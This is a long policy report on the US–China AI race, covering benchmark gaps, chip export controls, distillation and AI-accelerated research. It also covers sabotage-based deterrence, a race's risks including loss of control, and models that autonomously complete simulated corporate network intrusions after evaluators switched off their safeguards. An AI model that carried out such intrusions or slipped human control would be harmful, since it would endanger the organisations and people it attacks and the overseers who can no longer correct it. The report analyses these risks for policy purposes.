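| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

### Turning scores into months

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about the same in late March, so DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind.

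Another way to measure the lag is to divide the gap in points by how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model at the time, scored 154.0, which is 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. At 14 points a year, that lead is also eight months.

The two methods don't always agree. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap implies a lag of seven months, but they estimated four. The frontier may have been rising faster than its earlier trend, which would explain the difference. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, enough to move the lag by two or three months in either direction.

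CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

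### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap depend most on which tests are used. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, a mathematics contest | 96% | 96% |
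| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (non-public set) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, translating software between languages (non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The models' scores are close on well-known public tests, where both are near the maximum and developers may have trained on similar questions. Their scores are far apart on the two non-public tests and on hacking. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It gave equal weight to five fields, so hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 is weakest, count for two-fifths of the overall score. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics would reasonably estimate a shorter lag.

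A third way to estimate the gap is to ask users which models they prefer. The website Arena shows people two models' answers to the same request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked first in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios concluded in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

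A week later, the British and American government evaluators UK AISI and CAISI published hacking tests of the same model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which users cannot do. Furman thinks hacking is one of the few areas where having the best model matters, so this gap is better evidence about national power than Arena's votes on websites.

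News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores rise on each scale. On a rating scale like Arena's, the percentage means little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often users preferred one model to another.

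Graylin's estimate of two to three months is close to the gap implied by the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose. Estimates based on broader or non-public tests are mostly between four and eight months, and seem more reliable.

### Whether the gap has grown so far

The lag in Epoch's data goes up and down. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, about four months behind the American frontier. The best Chinese score in Epoch's table barely changed during the rest of the year, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154, so the lag had doubled by December. K3 then narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026. Edwards and Emberson found a four-month lag for open-weight models, slightly longer than the three months Epoch found in October 2025, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

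The gap in months shows no clear trend, but a gap of the same length now means a larger difference in capability. When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, they were doubling about every seven months, so a model seven months ahead could handle tasks twice as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with the same lead can handle tasks nearly four times as long.

All these comparisons use models that the public can try or that developers have announced, which hides part of the lead. OpenAI showed results from its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 had still not matched o3 almost a year after the announcement, although the version OpenAI released was not identical to the one it had announced. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have more reason to release a strong model quickly because they are trying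 to prove that they have caught up.

Mistral, France's best-known AI company, was further behind. In May 2025 it released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek released one that month that scored about 142.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest AI data centres in China, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images, then used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips were probably there.

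They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a common unit. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Horinger's total could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the highest figure is about 12% of Colossus 2's. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

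Chip production is even less equal. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

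Wang puts the American advantage at only about seven to one because the comparison includes all the computing capacity each country has, including Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own. If China could get no more foreign chips, the ratio would move towards the wider gap in chip production as those chips wore out.

Memory is currently Huawei's biggest constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to get data quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from almost three times now, so Huawei's slower chips will become the bigger problem.

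Running a finished model is easier on Chinese chips than training a new one, because it depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's B200 reads memory less than twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. China could therefore keep using AI without American chips and could probably keep training large models, but it would have far fewer chips for experiments.

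### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a laboratory to catch up is to read what its competitors publish. Chinese laboratories usually publish a detailed paper with each major model, as Graylin notes, so a method that works for DeepSeek soon reaches Moonshot and Alibaba. American companies publish less about their best models. Open-weight models pass on more than a paper does, because another company can download the parameters and continue training them instead of starting from nothing. American companies can also build on Chinese models. Cursor, for example, presented a coding model as its own that turned out to be a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

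Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model. The follower opens accounts with the stronger model's developer, often through intermediaries, and sends the model large numbers of questions. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of creating training data, especially for long tasks such as programming. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, and imitation alone won't make its model better than the one it copies.

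In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July. The article also quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since Chinese researchers publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American companies distil each other's models too.

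The DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap would widen from three to six months now to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. If they are right, distillation has narrowed the gap by three to six months. That is a large share of China's progress in catching up, but China would still be less than a year behind without it. American companies have been trying to stop distillation since September. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts.

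Followers also need chips. Smugglers supplied Chinese companies with some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the current choice for training frontier models, until the United States cracked down about a year ago. Renting then became more popular. Chinese companies paid data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia to train their models on Nvidia chips, which was legal because the chips never entered China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. It is also probably more than the combined capacity of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year, which would equal roughly 750,000 H100s if each chip had half an H100's speed.

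Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power this way, and that this computing power was vital to training Kimi K3. Kimi K3 persuaded many people that China had caught up, but it depended on American chips. It is therefore good evidence that Chinese researchers are skilled, but weak evidence that China could keep up its current pace alone.

Theft and the movement of staff are harder to measure. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and notes that the company accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool. There is no public evidence that China has stolen a frontier model. Wang notes that higher pay and better access to chips draw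 many Chinese researchers to the United States. If American companies stopped frontier work, some of them might return to China.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy has changed direction several times since the first broad controls.

| Date | What the United States did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips |
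| October 2023 | Restricted those chips as well | Nvidia designed the H20, with much less computing power but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Memory became Huawei's main constraint |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | In August it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee | China required its companies to get approval before buying |
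| November 2026 | Extended controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Data centres abroad had to seek licences |

The H200 decision could have given China much more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Graylin, citing remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reports that China had apparently bought none by the spring of 2026. The Chinese government was pressing companies to buy domestic chips instead. It was willing to slow its own laboratories in the short run to depend less on the United States, which suggests that it would also accept slower progress if American supplies ended.

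The November 2026 rule closes the loophole Anthropic complained about in May. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Existing data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get their licences. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Parekh reports that on 17 November, a day after the government filed the rule, Nvidia said it was halting all sales to China. Chinese companies may still find ways to rent chips through proxies.

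### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

Graylin argues that the controls have backfired. By his account, the gap in models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three months as the controls tightened, and the shortage pushed Chinese companies to make more efficient models and their own chips. Some evidence supports this. Epoch's partly speculative estimates imply that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only five points lower. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

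But the gap narrowed while the controls were still easy to avoid. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Later, laboratories rented or smuggled the chips they could not buy. The efficiency figures also don't separate better engineering from distillation, which lets a company reach a given score with less computation of its own.

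Export controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking. China cannot buy the lithography machines it needs for the densest chips, and Somala and Bye do not expect it to build its own until after 2030. Brookings reports that a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, though it attributes this partly to a lack of capital. The controls have probably also made China try harder to replace foreign chips, so they could slow China at first and still lead to Chinese substitutes years later.

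RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The prediction about computing power has been more accurate than the one about models. In December, Chinese models were still about nine points behind on Epoch's index.

Chinese companies have never before faced restrictions on smuggling, renting and distillation all at once. If their models are still only four to eight months behind in late 2027, that will be strong evidence that China can continue without much American help. A lag of well over a year would suggest that much of its recent speed depended on that help.

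### Whether AI research is widening the gap

On the winner-take-all view, the leader will pull away as AI does more of the research. METR found in October 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

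How much faster research gets when agents complete 46% of such tasks depends on how much of a researcher's time those tasks take up. If they take up half, and the agents finish their share instantly and nobody has to check the results, the remaining work takes 77% of the original time, so the researcher is 1.3 times as fast. If they take up all of it, the researcher is 1.85 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to run would reduce both numbers.

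Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and investment. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The effect may have grown during the autumn, or it may always have been there but been too small to stand out in the index. Either way, the evidence for a large speed-up comes mainly from one company.

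Chinese laboratories can also use AI agents for research, but agents are expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A laboratory short of chips has to choose between running agents and running the experiments they design. This is a good reason to expect research by AI agents to widen the gap, even if both countries have similar models.

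If American progress sped up, the catch-up lag would not grow right away. Suppose China is seven months behind when American progress doubles in speed, and Chinese progress does not change. For the next seven months, Chinese models would still be reaching levels that American models passed before the speed-up, so the measured lag would stay at seven months.

| Months after the speed-up | Measured lag | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old speed |
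|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 |
| 6 | 7 months | 13 |
| 12 | 9.5 months | 19 |
| 24 | 15.5 months | 31 |

Amodei dates the recent acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If he is right, and China has not sped up as well, the lag should begin to grow in early 2027. The new limits on rented chips will take full effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any increase comes from AI research and how much from the limits.

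## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting power

The United States was once the only country with a weapon that could have decided a world war. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949. After those four years, the United States was the strongest country in the world, but it did not control the Soviet Union.

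### Four years alone with the bomb

The atomic bombs helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. Afterwards they let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend western Europe against a larger Soviet army, but they did not get that army out of eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs, to Britain. The blockade lasted another ten months, and an airlift of food and coal did more than the bombers to defeat it.

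Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and its officers did not know where most of the Soviet nuclear plants were. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of the country's industry without forcing it to surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun western Europe.

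American leaders also thought they had more time. Three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts who had not yet heard about it still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

Some differences between bombs and AI make an AI lead look more useful. Unlike a bomb, AI can help design its successor. Truman could not use a bomb without killing tens of thousands of people, whereas a government can use AI to spy, hack or make money without starting a war. The United States had to produce plutonium for each bomb, but a model's owner can copy the model onto every suitable chip it has. Four years would also be a much larger lead in AI. METR currently estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate,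 four years would bring about 13 doublings, and the leader's models could handle tasks roughly 10,000 times as long.

Other differences suggest that a lead in AI would be harder to turn into lasting power than the American nuclear monopoly was. The American lead in AI is a matter of months, and China has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the monopoly. Private companies own the frontier models, whereas the American government owned its bombs, so a government that wanted to dominate the world with AI would first have to get its own companies to cooperate. Segal describes a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran.

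### Deterrence by sabotage

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* less than two months after he placed the newspaper advertisement about "the AI war". He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The three argue that a country that tried to win outright would probably fail, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

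Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their infrastructure through hacking, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could stop them from retaliating too. A rival cannot safely wait to see whether the leader gains a strategic monopoly, because the rival would be at the leader's mercy if the leader controlled its superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control. The rival therefore has a reason to disable the leader's AI project early, and a leader that expects this has a reason not to start one.

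They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the United States and China. A rival could choose from increasingly aggressive steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
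| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The leader could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could attack before construction finished. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather both countries agreed not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

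Deterrence needs a clear red line, and AI development may not have one. In 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy could say exactly what the Soviets had to remove. AI improves gradually, and the same model may write software for customers and help design its successor. If the red line were AI speeding up AI research, the United States has arguably crossed it already, without any known attack on its data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but that leaders might risk war if they could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

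Rivals might not see a company pull ahead, because it can keep its best model for internal research. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy enough that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most AI companies. This may have been true in 2025, but models that are good at finding such flaws also help companies fix them. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a developer may mistake covert sabotage for a bug. The sabotage would still slow the project down, but it could hardly deter a developer who did not notice it.

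Data centres are also spread out. Bombing one destroys its chips, but the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere. Chinese companies have rented much of their best computing power in Malaysia and Indonesia, so an American strike on a Chinese project might have to hit a country uninvolved in the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could threaten other targets, but that is an ordinary threat of war, and a nuclear-armed rival might not believe it.

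Sabotage seems more likely to slow the leader than to stop it. If sabotage worked well, it would weaken both the claim that the race is winner-take-all and the claim that AI development would continue if one country stopped, since a country that stopped its own development could also stop its rivals.

### What the winner of a race risks

In their October 2026 paper on the triple risk, Matthew Rendall and two colleagues identify three risks: that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race leads to war, and that the winner loses control of its own AI. People who want to race already worry about the first risk, which by itself is a reason to go faster, but the other two would hurt even the winner.

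Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the triple risk paper cites, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to do this. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to launch in a crisis. They add that a weaker country might let AI decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision.

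Leaders can count missiles and planes, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities. Two countries could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war, perhaps because one did not know that the other had already hacked its forces. A country with a real lead would have trouble using it to threaten a rival that doubted the lead, or one that believed in it so firmly that it attacked first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

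A race raises the risk of losing control of AI mainly by leaving less time for safety research. It also makes developers more secretive and joint research harder. When several developers could each build a dangerous system, the outcome for everyone may depend on the least cautious one.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton considered a risk of more than three in a million unacceptable, and calculations put the risk below that. Roussel and colleagues assign a racing country a 15% chance of losing control, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit. But the 15% figure is a guess based on surveys, and nobody can yet calculate the risk from AI as physicists could calculate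 the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet missile would have threatened Americans too. The leading country in AI has the same reason to want its rival's systems to be safe. But it would give up more by sharing than the United States did, because methods that make a model easier to control often make it more useful.

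### Whether one country could outgrow the others

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it has more than half of world output and keeps its technology to itself. How much it would have to grow to dominate depends on its starting share. The table applies his growth formula to two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other.

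| Leading bloc's starting share of output | Its growth by the time it reaches 90% | The other bloc's growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 36-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 1.6-fold |

A bloc with a bare majority would have to keep its technology secret through a 36-fold expansion, which seems very hard. A bloc that started with 70% would have a much easier task.

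No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies with an example in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could recover quickly if its economy were doubling every year. He thinks the leader would more plausibly reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

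Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to start the process. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and a single country would not have the problem, because its government could stop one part of the economy from breaking away. The problem seems serious for an American-led bloc, whose smaller members would have good reason to wonder whether they would be left behind next.

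Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years, or grow by about 40% a year, for one country to produce nearly all of the world's output. No such growth had begun by late 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

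Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He noted that most of the money for data centres is spent on imports. The leading country's spending is therefore helping other economies grow, which Davidson's leader would have to prevent.

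Gains at one stage of work can also shrink before they reach customers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economies adopt AI slowly. They are weak evidence against Davidson, whose argument applies only once machines can do both physical and office work. A better early sign of his scenario would be factories where robots build most of the next generation of robots.

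The economic route may also be more realistic against smaller countries than against China. Segal warns that if frontier AI keeps needing enormous computing power and begins to improve itself, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up. The United States and China could then both outgrow the rest of the world without either dominating the other.

### What a lead in hacking is worth

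In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that built the simulation. By December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulation, the institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

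Zero Energy imitates a large company's network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to see whether a model could find its own route. Both Astra models did so in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

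The low cost matters to states because skilled hackers are scarce. Even at several times $50 a run, a government with an unrestricted copy of the model could attack 10,000 networks for a few million dollars. Many companies, hospitals and local utilities are probably no better protected than the simulated network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience.

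The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. A real team might notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords. States protect their most important systems even better. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested that model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest group, called Elite.

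Breaking into a network also does not give a country lasting control over it. An attack that blacks out a city reveals the intrusion, and engineers can usually restore the power and fix the vulnerability. The victim still has its army and nuclear weapons. An attacker that stays hidden can spy for years, but it loses its access if it uses it to do obvious damage. Success against Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a leading country could steal secrets and cause widespread disruption, but very weak evidence that it could make a nuclear power surrender.

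The advantage may not last long either. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones in simulated network attacks. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the four-month gap it found on narrower tasks. If the lag stays at seven months, anyone with enough chips could run a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

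Criminals already benefit from this spread. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. The attackers exploited old weaknesses that organisations had not fixed. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If Chismon is right, a country that used its lead to attack would have only months to strengthen its own networks before others could launch similar attacks against it.

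A leader could try to make a short advantage last by using it to repeatedly sabotage its rival's training runs and steal its research, while using its own models to protect its own data centres. The rival would then lose the quieter options for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It would have to either accept a growing gap or threaten to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed leader.

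## How the United States sustains AI through money and law

American AI development runs mainly on private money. The federal government adds little cash by comparison, but it helps companies with taxes, land, permits and law. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in spending for 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. The table shows how long the main federal sums would last at that rate.

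| Federal money | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts of 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | up to $800 million | 11 hours |
| Non-defence AI research, 2025 fiscal year | $3.3 billion | 2 days |
| Purchase of a stake in Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 5 days |
| Grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022, over several years | $39 billion | 22 days |

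The comparison is rough because much of the companies' money pays for data centres that serve customers, some of them abroad, and the table leaves out most military spending. The Pentagon, for example, requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, though most of that was for drones and other vehicles. But the gap is so wide that a fairer comparison would hardly change it.

Tax law probably gives the companies more cash than any of these programmes does. Since 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers in the United States in the year it starts using them, instead of over about five years. If half of the $650 billion went on such servers, the deduction would cut that year's taxes by about $68 billion at the federal rate of 21%, provided the companies had enough profit to tax. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save them about $14 billion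 in the first year. The companies would repay the difference later through smaller deductions, so the government would in effect be lending them about $55 billion without interest.

Chip factories get more direct help. TSMC, for example, won a grant of up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona, where it plans to invest $165 billion. Companies that start building chip factories by the end of 2026 can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of the cost.

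In August 2025 the government also bought about 10% of Intel, paying with money it had already awarded to the company, mostly under the CHIPS Act. The Act provides for grants, loans and other agreements with chip makers, and critics questioned whether that covers buying shares. Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models, so the stake will do little for AI in the near term. It could matter in the 2030s if the United States lost access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

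### What the president's orders do

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. At its launch, President Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reports. The plan has no legal force of its own. Trump signed three executive orders with it, on data centre permits, AI exports and political bias in the AI that the government buys, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The government has not always coordinated its AI work well. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that five agencies launched overlapping projects on trustworthy AI in the 2025 fiscal year.

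The order on permits covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. The Energy Department had already picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Environmental and land laws give the agencies these powers, and the order directs how they use them. But data centres also need electricity, and how quickly they get connected depends largely on state regulators and local utilities, which the order doesn't bind.

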